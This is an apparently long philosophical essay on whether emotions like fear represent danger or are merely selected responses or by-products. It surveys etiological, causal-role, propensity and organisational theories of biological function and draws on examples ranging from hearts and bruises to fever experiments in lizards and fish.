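# Emotions as Selected Indicators or Causal By-products

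## What the question asks

Fear tends to come with danger, sadness with loss and anger with insult. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about why. On one view, emotions exist because they carried information about these situations that the rest of the organism could use. On another, emotions are useful reactions, or side effects of useful reactions, and the information in them is incidental, like the information a limp carries about an injury.

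A bruised shin, a sounding smoke alarm and a hiker's fear of a snake all carry information about their causes. A doctor can infer a blow from the bruise, a neighbour can infer a fire from the alarm, and a companion who notices the hiker's fright can infer that something ahead is dangerous. Unlike the bruise, the alarm was built to warn of fires, and the people in the house leave when they hear it. If it goes off over burnt toast, it has given a false alarm. A bruise caused by a clotting disorder rather than a blow may lead a doctor to a false conclusion, but the bruise itself is not false. The question is whether fear is like the alarm or the bruise in this respect.

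### Signs that cannot be wrong

A natural sign is a state that reliably occurs with something else and so carries information about it, whether or not it has a purpose or an audience. Smoke is a natural sign of fire, spots on the face are a sign of measles, and the rings in a trunk are a sign of the tree's age. These examples come from *Gut Reactions* (2004), by the philosopher Jesse Prinz.

Natural signs cannot be wrong, as H. P. Grice showed in *Meaning* (1957). It is contradictory to say that a patient's spots meant measles but that he did not have measles. If he did not have it, the spots never meant measles, even if the doctor thought they did. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but one can add without contradiction that there is room inside and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice explained cases like the bell by what people intend others to recognise. This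 explanation does not apply to fear, since nobody intends anything by being startled at a snake, but his contrast between the spots and the bell holds without it.

Lava and dry ice can produce smoke too, but such cases involve no error on either of two definitions of what smoke indicates. Fred Dretske, whose work on information is the starting point for much of this debate, used a strict definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out. On this definition, one thing indicates another only if the other really obtains and, given certain background conditions, is sure to obtain, so smoke from dry ice does not indicate fire. Prinz uses a looser definition, on which a state carries information about whatever reliably causes it. Smoke in a place full of lava and dry ice then means "fire or lava or dry ice", which is true every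 time.

Beliefs are different because they can be wrong. Suppose that Joan glimpses a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Any account of what beliefs are about has to allow for her mistake, but the simplest causal account doesn't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. If a belief is about whatever causes it, and a fox causes Joan's belief, then her belief is about foxes as well as cats. Its content becomes "a cat or a small fox", which makes it true. The same reasoning would make any other mistaken belief true.

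Dretske's remedy was to appeal to functions, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin when it secretes none. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating cats and still occur when there is no cat. On this account, a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. It has accuracy conditions, meaning the world must be a certain way for it to be correct, and it misrepresents when the world is not that way.

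The smoke alarm got its function from its makers. Fear had no makers, but some alarms have no designer. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. According to Ruth Millikan, another philosopher of biological function, the splash represents danger at that place and time because diving helped the ancestors of today's beavers when splashes coincided with danger. When there is no danger, the splash is false and the divers waste their energy. If fear is an alarm, it is something like this splash inside a single animal, with one part producing it and other parts acting on it. Most philosophers who hold this view say that natural selection or learning gives fear its function, though rival accounts of function exist.

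### What an emotion contains

Theorists agree more about what a typical episode of emotion contains than about which states count as emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous (an appraisal is an evaluation of how something affects one's interests). The hiker's heart rate and blood pressure rise, and the hiker has an unpleasant feeling. The hiker's eyelids rise, the jaw drops, attention fixes on the bear, and the hiker is ready to run.

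Theorists have long disagreed about which of these parts makes the episode fear. In the 1880s, William James identified an emotion with the feeling of one's own bodily changes. Others identify it with the appraisal or with the readiness to act. The disagreement matters here because the parts may have different evolutionary histories. Selection could have preserved the readiness to run because running saves lives, while the feeling that accompanies it arose as a by-product.

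The hiker's fear is about the bear, and in some sense it also presents the bear as dangerous. Philosophers since Anthony Kenny have distinguished the particular object of the fear, which is the bear, from its formal object, which is danger, the property that anything must have for fear of it to be fitting. People who ask whether fear represents anything usually mean the formal object. Prinz gives the example of a parent grieving over a child's death. The parent has a thought that represents the death and, joined to it, a sadness that represents that there has been a loss. Either can outlast the other.

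Philosophers often turn to psychology for a list of formal objects. The psychologist Richard Lazarus (1993) proposed that each of about fifteen emotions has its own core relational theme, a relation between a person and the environment that bears on the person's well-being. The theme of anger is "a demeaning offense against me and mine", that of fright is "an immediate, concrete, and overwhelming physical danger", and that of sadness is an irrevocable loss. The themes are relational because the same event can bear differently on different people. Lazarus imagines two spouses in the same argument, one of whom takes it as a slight and gets angry, while the other takes it as a threat to the marriage and gets anxious. Similarly, an event is a loss only to someone who valued what is gone.

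Lazarus meant the themes to capture how a person interprets a situation. Prinz takes them to be the situations themselves, the losses and dangers that an emotion may or may not represent accurately. The question of whether sadness occurred without its theme arises only on Prinz's reading, so that reading is the one that matters for questions of accuracy.

### Four claims

With these terms in hand, "emotions carry information about danger, loss and offence" turns out to cover at least four different claims:

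1. Emotions reliably occur with certain circumstances, as fear does with danger.
2. Natural selection preserved emotions.
3. Natural selection preserved emotions because they indicated those circumstances.
4. Emotions represent those circumstances, so that an emotion is inaccurate when its circumstance is absent.

No claim in this list implies the next, but people often offer evidence for one claim as evidence for the one after it.

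Tree rings show that a state can reliably accompany something even if selection did not preserve it. A trunk forms rings because its growth speeds up and slows down with the seasons. The rings match the years very closely, but nobody thinks that trees with clearer rings left more seedlings because of it.

The eye blink shows that selection can preserve a reaction for some reason other than what it indicates. Smith and Lazarus (1990), in *Emotion and Adaptation*, observe that to meet a need, an animal must detect that its circumstances bear on the need and behave in a way that serves it. A reflex links the two rigidly, with one kind of stimulus triggering one fixed movement. Blinks reliably occur when objects fly at the face, so they are natural signs of such objects, and selection almost certainly preserved them. But it did so because closing the lid protected the eye. No other part of the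 animal uses the blink as a guide to what is coming. The sensory signal that triggers the blink may well have been preserved for what it indicates, but the blink itself was selected only as a response.

Smith and Lazarus think that emotions evolved from reflexes as animals and their surroundings grew more complex. A smell, a sound or a moving shadow can each be the sign of a predator, and the best response varies. On their account, emotions made the link between stimulus and response more flexible, so that many different stimuli can produce fear and fear can lead to many different actions. This flexibility makes fear look more like information that the rest of the animal can use. It does not settle whether fear is information, since a general-purpose state of readiness would also have many triggers and lead to many actions.

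The step from indicating to representing is the most disputed of the three. The standard example is a kind of ocean bacterium that lives without oxygen and contains tiny magnets, which line up with the magnetic field and so steer it down into sediment where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead these bacteria up to their deaths. Whether their internal magnets are then in error depends on what those magnets are for. If their function is to indicate oxygen-poor sediment, they misrepresent where it lies, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are accurate even though the bacteria die. Selection for indicating one was also selection for indicating the other, because the magnets pick out the sediment only by way of the field. So there may have been selection for indicating something without any fact about what would count as a mistake. The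 smoke alarm set off by burnt toast raises the same doubt, since it was wrong about fire and right about smoke, although its manufacturer can say which it was meant to detect.

Dretske responded by requiring more of a representation than a function to indicate. For a time he held that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing could represent it determinately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that this seems to rule out representations produced by innate sensory systems, and it would presumably rule out an unlearned fear of looming shapes too. Prinz holds that a mental state represents whatever evolution or learning set it in place to detect, and that in cases like the bacterium's we need to work out more carefully what that was. Anyone who agrees with him will think the third claim is enough to establish the fourth. Someone who thinks representation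 requires more can accept that selection preserved fear as a guide to danger and still deny that fear has any content that could be true or false.

### What depends on the answer

The question affects whether an emotion can be mistaken at all. Goffin (2023), in *Better Scared Than Sorry*, describes a man, Jack, who is frightened by a noise in the jungle that turns out to be a branch moving in the wind, and a woman who is startled by a snake in a 3D film although she knows it is not there. Both reactions would naturally be called false alarms, but whether they are literally mistaken depends on what fear is. If fear represents danger, Jack was in error in the same sense as Joan with her fox. If fear is a selected response, his was like a blink at a fly that would have missed the eye: wasted, but not something anyone would call false. Calling his fear mistaken would then be a figure of speech.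 Goffin sets aside whether Jack's fear was reasonable, which is a separate question because a reasonable fear can be inaccurate, just as a reasonable belief can be false.

This distinction disappears if we say that fear represents whatever is scary to the person who has it, because then, as Prinz points out, nobody's fear is ever wrong. Danger has to be something that can exist without the fear and be absent when the fear is present. Radiation, for example, would be dangerous even if nobody knew to be afraid of it. Prinz's example of an emotion occurring without the thing it represents is sadness brought on by alcohol or music when nothing has been lost.

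The answer also affects whether emotions are evidence about value. People defend their anger by citing the other person's tone of voice, and if anger represents slights, they are citing grounds for thinking it accurate. Some philosophers go further and treat emotions as perceptions of value. On that theory, *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* explains, shame might justify the belief that one has done something monstrous, much as sight justifies beliefs about colours and shapes. An emotion that was merely a by-product, like a bruise, could still be evidence to someone who already knew what tends to cause it, but only in the way that smoke is evidence of fire. It could not present a value to the person feeling it. Even an emotion that does represent value is poor evidence if it is usually wrong.

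The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists among the field's newer questions whether artificial systems could have emotions even if they can't experience anything. If reliable co-occurrence with danger were enough for fear, any internal state that rose and fell with threats to the machine would qualify, and such states are easy to build. If fear is a representation of danger in Dretske and Prinz's sense, the machine would also need the state to have the function of indicating danger, so that it could misrepresent it. A machine has no ancestors to inherit that function from, so the function would have to come from its design or training.

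## Functions as selected effects, and the rival accounts

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. The thump is a natural sign, since a doctor can tell from it that the heart is beating, how fast, and sometimes what is wrong with it, but nobody thinks that hearts are for thumping. If Dretske and Prinz are right that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something, then fear represents danger only if it has the function of indicating danger, as the heart has the function of pumping blood. If indicating danger is more like the thump, fear may be a sign of danger, as a bruise is a sign of injury, but it does not represent danger. A theory of function has to explain why pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not. It also has to allow that a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because a state that could not fail at its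 function could not give a false alarm.

### Wright's analysis

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, and the pumping is a consequence of having a heart. Thumping is also a consequence of having a heart, but hearts are not there because they thump. The analysis also applies to artefacts such as smoke alarms, which are on the ceiling because they detect smoke.

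Some things that have no function also meet Wright's conditions. In a standard counterexample, adapted from Christopher Boorse, a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one. The small rock would wash away without the larger rock on top of it, so holding up the larger rock is both a consequence of the small rock's being there and the reason it is still there. Yet the small rock has no function, and if it slipped it would not have malfunctioned.

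Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, found a further problem with Wright's use of "because". Wright denied that "because X does Z" was short for "because things like X did Z in the past". What hearts do now must then explain why they are there now, and Wright never said how it could. The problem is worse for a heart that cannot pump, since it does no pumping that could explain why it is there.

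### Millikan and Neander on the heart

Millikan's solution was to make the history explicit. Theories that do this are called etiological because they define a trait's function by the causes that explain why the trait is there. Roughly, a heart has pumping as its "proper function" if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier hearts that pumped, and exists partly because they did. Those earlier hearts circulated blood, which kept their owners alive long enough to have offspring, who inherited the genes for building hearts. The rock in the stream is not a copy of anything, so it has no proper function.

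A diseased heart has the function of pumping, even if it has never pumped, because it has the same ancestry as a healthy one. Millikan points out that resembling things that work is not enough, since a piece of driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being one. A function also does not require frequent success, so a mating display can have the function of attracting mates even if most performances fail.

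Millikan also allows an item to get a "derived" function from whatever produced it. If a mechanism has the function of producing things that suit the circumstances, its products have functions too, even when they are the first of their kind. A child's learned fear of a particular dog could therefore have a derived function, even though none of the child's ancestors encountered that dog.

Karen Neander's version is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes the function of a body part to be whatever parts of that type did that added to the ancestors' inclusive fitness (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and so caused the genes for that part to be selected. Neander and Millikan agree about hearts but disagree about what kind of claim they are making. Critics had objected that William Harvey knew what the heart was for in the seventeenth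 century, before the theory of natural selection existed. Millikan replied that the theory describes what functions turn out to be, as chemistry describes water as H2O, rather than what people have in mind when they talk about functions. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) thought Millikan was wrong to give up on analysing concepts, and took the relevant concept to be the one modern biologists use.

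Both versions need a way to exclude thumping from the heart's functions. Ancestral hearts thumped whenever they pumped, so animals with thumping hearts left more descendants than animals without them.

### Sober's toy

In *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober dealt with this by describing his son's toy. A closed cylinder contains a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. When someone shakes the cylinder, each ball drops until it reaches a disc it can't pass through, and the smallest balls end up at the bottom. Balls of the same size are also the same colour, and the smallest are black. Shaking therefore sends the black balls to the bottom, but only because they are small. Sober says that there was selection *of* black balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* smallness only.

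Sober (2008) draws the same distinction for populations in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. There is selection of a trait if individuals who have it are on average fitter than those who lack it, and selection for the trait only if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. So there was selection of thumping hearts, but selection for pumping. On the etiological theory, only selection for an effect gives a trait a function, so the thump is a by-product.

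By-products like this are common in genetics. A single gene can have two effects, one useful and one neutral or harmful, and selection for the useful effect spreads both. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a useless gene can spread because its neighbour is useful. A trait can therefore be universal in a species, or have spread under selection, without having a function.

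### Spandrels, vestiges and exaptations

Biologists have names for three ways in which a trait's usefulness and its selection history can come apart.

A spandrel is a trait that exists because of how the rest of the organism is built. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin took the word from architecture in 1979. Anyone who rests a dome on round arches gets tapering triangular surfaces between the arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fit these surfaces so well that a visitor might think the builders made the surfaces for the mosaics. A spandrel has no function, however useful it is, unless selection has since favoured it for that use. A bruise seems to be a clear case. A blow breaks blood vessels, the blood collects under the skin, and the skin is thin enough for it to show.

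A vestige is what remains of a trait that used to have a function. An emu's wings descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but the emu cannot fly, so flight is no longer their function.

An exaptation is a trait that now has a use it was not originally selected for. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term in 1982. One of their examples came from Darwin, who noted that the gaps between a young mammal's skull bones help it through the birth canal, but that young birds and reptiles, which only need to get out of an egg, have them too. On the etiological theory, easing birth would be a use of the gaps but not their function, unless selection later preserved them because they eased birth. The function of penguins' flippers changed in this way, from flying to swimming. Suppose that disgust first kept people away from rotten food and later came to be directed at cheats. It would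 have the function of indicating cheats only if selection, or a similar process, had then favoured it for doing so.

### Four rivals and the thump

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denied that functions explain why natural things such as hearts are there. He made an exception for artefacts. The pointer of a sundial is there because someone put it there to show the time. But nobody put hearts into animals, and he argued that explaining their presence by what they do is like explaining the height of a building by the length of its shadow. Suppose that a stone falls from a ruined building and sticks upright in an old mosaic, and the local people tell the time by its shadow for centuries. Cummins thinks that the stone now has the function of telling the time, although that isn't why it is there.

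On this view, a part has a causal-role function in a system if it can do something that helps explain some capacity of the whole system. On an assembly line, for example, each worker's function is whatever task one has to mention to explain how the line turns out the product. A function is always relative to such an explanation. The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the body transports oxygen and food.

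Cummins also considers an explanation in which making the thump would count as a function of the heart. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, together they make a "circulatory noise", and the heart gives this noise its throb. He does not rule the explanation out, but he thinks talk of functions is strained here. In his view, such an analysis is useful when it breaks down a sophisticated capacity into simpler, different ones organised in a complicated way. Adding up small noises to get a bigger one does not do that. He accepts that how well talk of functions fits is therefore a matter of degree.

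The shadow comparison does not work well against Millikan and Neander. A shadow never affects the height of its building, whereas the pumping of past hearts helped cause present ones. Justin Garson, who defends a selected-effects theory, makes the same point about zebras. On the leading account, stripes deter biting flies and striped zebras left more descendants as a result, so this past effect of stripes helps explain why zebras have them today.

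Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, looked to the future instead. They proposed that a trait has a function if it gives its owner a propensity that improves the chances of survival in its natural habitat. An animal can have such a propensity before it has any young, just as a glass is fragile before it breaks. The heart's pumping meets this condition, but so does its thump, since doctors listen to it to find disease and so save lives. Bigelow and Pargetter concede that "alerting doctors" sounds wrong as a function of the heartbeat. They explain that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping, which would be there whether or not it helped anyone, and suggest that a more careful version of the theory might exclude such cases. But excluding a trait for that reason means asking whether it is there because of what it does, which the propensity theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

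Organisational accounts, such as the one Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno published in 2009, start from how a living thing maintains itself. The heart supplies the other organs with blood and they keep the heart alive, so by pumping the heart helps to maintain itself. A part has a function if it contributes in this way to an organised system that maintains the part. The heart's thump has no function, because the body would maintain itself just as well with a silent heart. The account keeps Wright's idea that a function explains why something is there, but the explanation covers a single lifetime and needs no ancestors. A heart that can't pump is a difficulty for the account. It contributes nothing, so defenders need some further explanation of why it is malfunctioning and not merely functionless.

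Garson's generalised theory also allows for functions that arise within a lifetime, but it explains them by selection. The function of a trait is whatever activity caused its differential reproduction *or* its differential retention in a population. Neurons, for example, do not reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Trial-and-error learning also counts as selection. If an infant's piercing cry brings its father more often than a softer one does, and persists for that reason, the cry has acquired the function of bringing the father. On this theory, as on Millikan's and Neander's, thumping is not a function of the heart, because it has not caused hearts to be copied or retained.

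One obvious objection is that this theory gives functions to too many things. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but withstanding the waves is not the function of a rock's hardness. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion makes no difference to another's. Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against each other. Garson answered that members of a population have to interact with many others, not only with their neighbours, but critics pointed out that rocks in a tumbler do this. Garson accepts that the theory needs a substantive revision. Still, requiring copying would not exclude every such case, since clay crystals may undergo a kind of natural selection with copying, and they don't have functions either.

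The outcome matters for emotions because people have learned many of their fears and resentments. If Garson is right, learning can give an emotional disposition a function directly, and that function may conflict with an inherited one. For example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex, then acquired the function of pursuing cocaine in an addict. Garson regards such conflicts as an interesting consequence of the theory, not an objection to it.

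### Hard cases for the etiological theory

If a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for, the emu's wings still seem to be for flying. Bigelow and Pargetter counted this against the etiological theory. In the early 1990s, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths worked out the reply that only recent selection counts. Selection continues after every member of a species has a trait, because it removes new mutations that damage the trait. When it stops removing them, the trait loses its function. But selection needs variation, and for a time there may be none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Schwartz's proposal that the trait keeps its function during such periods as long as it remains useful.

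If this reply is right, evidence about our ancestors' lives on the savannah is not enough to establish an emotion's present function. Evidence that fear of snakes saved lives a million years ago shows what the fear was for then. It has that function now only if selection kept maintaining it until fairly recently, and nobody has said exactly how recently.

New traits cause the opposite trouble. Suppose that a mutation gives one animal a slower heartbeat that improves its chances of survival. On the propensity theory the slower beat has a function straight away, and Bigelow and Pargetter think this the more natural thing to say, because it allows us to say that the trait survived because of its function. On the etiological theory it is only a lucky accident until copies of it exist because of what it did. (The same goes for "Swampman", an exact double of a person that forms by chance and has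 no history.)

Etiological theorists mostly accept this verdict. They can still agree that the mutation is beneficial and that its benefits explain why it spreads, while denying that it is already supposed to do anything. Some rival theories also have trouble with new traits. According to The Brains Blog's *Selection is Inescapable*, theories that tie functions to contributions to an organism's goals must require those contributions to be regular, because otherwise any lucky benefit would create a function. Rita Marley's dreadlocks may have saved her life by slowing a bullet, but slowing bullets is not the function of hair. The first animal with a slower heartbeat has no record of regular benefits either.

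In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini raised the most radical objection, that there is no fact about which of two inseparable traits selection favoured. If hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping, it must be true that pumping would have spread without thumping, but thumping would not have spread without pumping. A breeder could make this true by having one trait in mind, but natural selection has no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini held that there are no laws of selection that could make it true instead. They concluded that selection cannot favour one of two traits that always occur together without favouring the other. If so, there would be no difference between a selected effect and a by-product that always accompanies it, and the etiological theory would fail.

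Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept such claims elsewhere. They agree that one can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by serving each without the other. Biologists can do the same with hearts by asking how an animal would fare if its heart pumped silently, or if it thumped without pumping. The experimenters are uncovering causes that exist independently of their minds.

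There are also generalisations about selection that hold whatever anyone intends. R. A. Fisher showed that in a randomly mating population with more males than females, where sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters. Fodor himself had granted that a toy that lets only round marbles through sorts for shape and not colour because of how its mechanism works, even if all the round marbles are red. Sober asks why there shouldn't be such mechanisms in nature. This seems decisive for the pump and the thump.

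The distinction between selection for and selection of does not help when both properties contributed causally to selection. A dragonfly has neurons that respond to small moving targets and direct it towards prey. The mosquitoes that dragonflies caught were small and nutritious, and each fact can help explain why selection favoured the neurons. Artiga therefore denies, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, that the distinction can settle what the neurons represent. The magnetic bacteria raised the same problem. The distinction can rule out thumping as the heart's function because hearts were selected for pumping, but selection for detecting danger may also have been selection for detecting the looming shapes and sudden noises that accompanied it.

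### The bruise and its causal roles

On an etiological theory, whether fear is like a bruise depends on whether fear exists because it indicated danger in the past. Bruises indicate blows, but they do not exist because earlier bruises did so.

On a causal-role theory, whether something functions as an indicator depends on what we are trying to explain. Cummins's definition allows us to treat a doctor and a patient as one system, and if we want to explain how the doctor finds hidden injuries, the bruise functions in that system as a sign of a blow. Unlike the doctor, anything that uses fear as a sign would be inside the same animal. The useful question is then whether other parts of the animal now use fear as a guide to danger, and how much this explains about what the animal can do. Experiments on living animals could answer this without evidence about their ancestors. The answer would not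 always match the etiological one, because an emotion that has only just acquired a use could be an indicator in Cummins's sense without having been selected as one.

Causal-role theories have more trouble explaining mistakes. For Cummins, a part can have a function only if it is able to perform it. One false alarm is no problem, since the frightened animal's fear can still respond to danger on other days. But suppose an illness leaves a man's anxiety with no connection to danger. On Cummins's theory, the anxiety no longer has the function of indicating danger, so it cannot be mistaken. On a selected-effects theory, it could still have that function and be wrong every time. Some philosophers who favour causal roles reply that a part malfunctions when it works differently from what is typical for its kind. Neander objects that a disease can become so widespread that it is typical, and the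 Brains Blog piece repeats her objection. On this view, if everyone had the man's illness, nobody's anxiety would be malfunctioning.

Millikan and Garson conclude that "function" has two senses, not that Cummins was wrong about functions. In Cummins's sense, clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, and explaining the cycle requires saying so, but a cloud that produces no rain has not failed at anything. A biologist who says that fear functions as a warning may be using the word only in this sense. Saying that a frightened man is mistaken about the danger, in the way that Joan is mistaken about the cat, requires the other sense, in which a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping.

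## How to tell an indicator from a response or a by-product

To ask whether fear is a selected indicator or a mere effect is to leave out the possibility that it is a selected response, like the blink. Evidence that an emotion helped our ancestors therefore cannot show, by itself, that it was an indicator and not a selected response. To tell the three apart, one can ask four questions about a state and the circumstance it might indicate:

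1. Does the state reliably occur with the circumstance?
2. Did selection preserve the state because of some effect it has?
3. Did that effect help only because the state occurred with the circumstance?
4. Does another part of the organism use the state as a guide to the circumstance?

For a selected indicator, the answer to all four questions is yes. For a selected response, only the answer to the last is no. For a by-product, the answer to the second is no, however much information the by-product carries. "Reliably" does not have to mean "usually", since an alarm for a rare disaster can be worth having even if most of its warnings are false.

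The third question deals with cases like horses' teeth. A buyer can tell a horse's age from its teeth because they come through and wear down on a fairly regular schedule. But selection preserved teeth because they grind grass, which is useful at any age, so they are neither an indicator of age nor a response to it.

For a blink, the answer to the third question is yes, because shutting the lid helps only when something is about to hit the eye. But a blink differs from an alarm in how it produces its benefit. *Liberal Representationalism* (Artiga, 2016) contrasts giving someone food with giving them a food signal. The food benefits them directly, whereas the signal lets them know when to act, and they benefit mainly from the thing signalled. The closed lid is like the food because it protects the eye itself, while the noise of a smoke alarm protects people only if they leave the house.

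People leaving the house are the alarm's consumers. Artiga, mostly following Millikan, argues in *Signaling without Cooperation* that having a consumer involves two systems. One has the function of producing a state when a certain circumstance holds. The other has the function of responding to that state in a way that helped in the past because the circumstance did hold. The two systems evolved together, and each benefited from the other. The beaver that slaps its tail and the beavers that dive in response fit this description, but the producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal.

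Kim Sterelny and Ulrich Stegmann object that signals don't require cooperation. Females of one firefly species copy the mating flashes of another and eat the males that turn up. The copied flash seems to mean that a female is willing to mate, although the males gain nothing by responding. This objection is less of a problem for fear, because the parts of a single animal mostly survive or die together.

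### The bruise in three parts

The bruise has been the standard example of a by-product so far, but only its colour is clearly one. The colour is a natural sign of a blow. It comes from the red pigment in leaked blood, which turns green and then yellow as the body breaks it down. Nothing suggests that selection preserved these colours for any effect of their own. Other mammals also bruise, but their fur hides the colours.

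The clearing of the blood is different. Scavenging cells move in, digest the dead blood cells and recover their iron. Selection very probably preserved this process because of what it does, and it helps only when there is loose blood to clear. But the cells deal with the blood themselves, and no other part of the body uses their work as a guide to the injury, so the clearing is a selected response. (The chemicals that attract the cells to the spot are better candidates for indicators.)

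Tenderness may well be an indicator. Damaged tissue releases substances that make nearby nerve endings more sensitive, so that even light pressure hurts. This protects the tissue only indirectly, by leading the person to shift their weight, guard the sore spot and avoid whatever caused the injury. Those efforts would be wasted if the tissue were healthy. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves repeatedly without noticing, which is good evidence that pain protects the rest of us by changing what we do. Tenderness would indicate damaged tissue, not a blow. It is least certain whether tenderness has a consumer, because it might work more like a brake on movement than like a gauge that the rest of the body uses.

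### Why the doctor doesn't count

Suppose a doctor sees a bruise on a patient's side, suspects internal bleeding and saves the patient's life. The bruise's visibility helped the patient, but it doesn't explain why the bruise was there, since the patient would have bruised in the same way if no doctor had ever learned to read bruises. However many patients doctors save this way, the colour would acquire the selected function of indicating injuries only if people who bruise more visibly survived more often because doctors notice, and passed the tendency on to their children.

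Garson's theory also allows learning to create functions, but that doesn't give the bruise a function. The doctor's training preserved a habit of inferring injuries from bruises, so if anything gained a function, it was that habit.

As Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones point out in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, people can use a red flag to represent danger, or take their aching muscles as a sign of an effective workout. But they could also have taken the flag or the ache to mean something else. Such signs get their content from the people who interpret them, whereas a belief has its content whether or not anyone interprets it. The ache may also have a use inside the body that doesn't depend on how the person interprets it, as tenderness seems to.

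Like the doctor, the hiker's companion uses a sign when he sees the hiker's fright and stops. This does not show that the function of fear is to inform others. Frightened faces may have evolved to warn other people, but showing this would require evidence about faces and the people who see them, and the conclusion would apply only to the face, not to the rest of the fear.

### Saliva and a hormone

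Salivation reliably accompanies eating, and selection preserved it because saliva helps digest food, which it can do only when food is present. Schroeter and colleagues say that salivation fits the presence of food, but they find it highly implausible that salivation represents food. Similarly, running away fits the presence of a predator without representing one. They conclude that we cannot infer that fear represents anything just because it fits some situations and not others.

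Sterelny thought that saliva was a problem for theories like Millikan's. The salivary glands produce it and it prepares the digestive system for food, so it seems to have a producer and a consumer, which would make it a representation of food. One of Artiga's replies is that signals are arbitrary in a way that saliva is not. Male stickleback fish attack anything with a red belly, and many other brain states could have linked the sight of red to the attack. The link between saliva and digestion is much tighter. His contrast between food and a food signal seems to give a better answer. Saliva moistens food and starts to break down its starch, and it would do the same in a dish, so it is part of digestion rather than a signal that guides it.

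The hormone vasopressin, by contrast, gets a yes to all four questions. When the blood becomes too concentrated, a region at the base of the brain releases vasopressin, which travels to the kidneys and makes them return more water to the blood. The hormone helps only because the kidneys respond to it when the blood needs diluting; it supplies no water itself. Peter Schulte cited vasopressin as something that generous theories wrongly count as a representation. Artiga is willing to count it as one, and notes that hormones are standardly described as signals between organs. Anyone who finds this absurd will need a stricter test for representation than the four questions. Being a selected indicator would not make fear much like a belief, since vasopressin is one too.

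### Fever

Research on fever shows that experiments can do a lot to help answer the second question, even though nobody can go back and watch selection preserve a trait. Fever could be a defence against infection or a side effect of it, like the colour of a bruise.

The physiologist Matthew Kluger thought fever was a defence. His *Is Fever Beneficial?* defined it as a rise in the temperature that the body works to maintain. Unlike a body in a sauna, which heats up even as it works to cool itself, a feverish body actively keeps itself hot. Each extra degree raises the metabolic rate by about 10 percent or more. Kluger argued that a reaction using so much energy would not have lasted throughout the vertebrates, and in many invertebrates, unless it helped. This argument has a gap, because selection can preserve a wasteful side effect if it comes with something whose benefits outweigh the waste.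 Inflammation, for example, may have been beneficial enough to persist even if the fever that came with it did nothing useful.

One way to close the gap is to change the temperature without changing the infection, much as Sober proposed to separate the heart's pumping from its thumping. This is possible with desert iguanas because they regulate their temperature largely by moving to warmer or cooler places. Kluger and two colleagues reported in *Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis* (1974) that iguanas in a chamber with a range of temperatures kept themselves close to 38.5 °C, and about two degrees warmer after an injection of bacteria.

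For *Fever and survival* (1975), Kluger's group infected iguanas with live bacteria and kept them at 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C. The higher temperatures significantly increased survival. In *Fever* (1976), 12 infected iguanas received sodium salicylate, a relative of aspirin that reduces fever. Five still warmed up by at least 0.6 °C and survived the week. The other seven developed no fever and died within three days.

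The drug experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The experimenters did not choose which lizards would warm up, so the seven that died may have stayed cool because they were already sicker. The 1975 experiment avoids this problem, because there the experimenters set the temperatures. A popular account, PBS's *Function of Fever*, adds that when 13 infected iguanas had access to sunlamps, the 12 that used them lived and the other one died. (It also gets the numbers in the drug experiment the wrong way round, so its figures need some caution.)

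Heat imposed by an experimenter may not have the same effects as a fever the animal controls. Haddad, Soliman and colleagues (2023), in *Fever integrates antimicrobial defences, inflammation control, and tissue repair*, criticise early studies for heating animals before infecting them or keeping them at peak temperatures too long. They let infected goldfish swim freely between water at 16 °C and water at 26 °C. For about a week the fish chose water two or three degrees warmer than uninfected fish did. By day 7 the researchers could no longer detect bacteria on these fish's wounds, whereas fish kept at a constant 26 °C took 10 days to reach that point and fish kept at 16 °C took 14. Each measurement used only five fish. The bacteria grew faster in the warmth, so the heat did not help by slowing their growth. Haddad and colleagues conclude that fever helps to regulate inflammation and is not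 a by-product of it.

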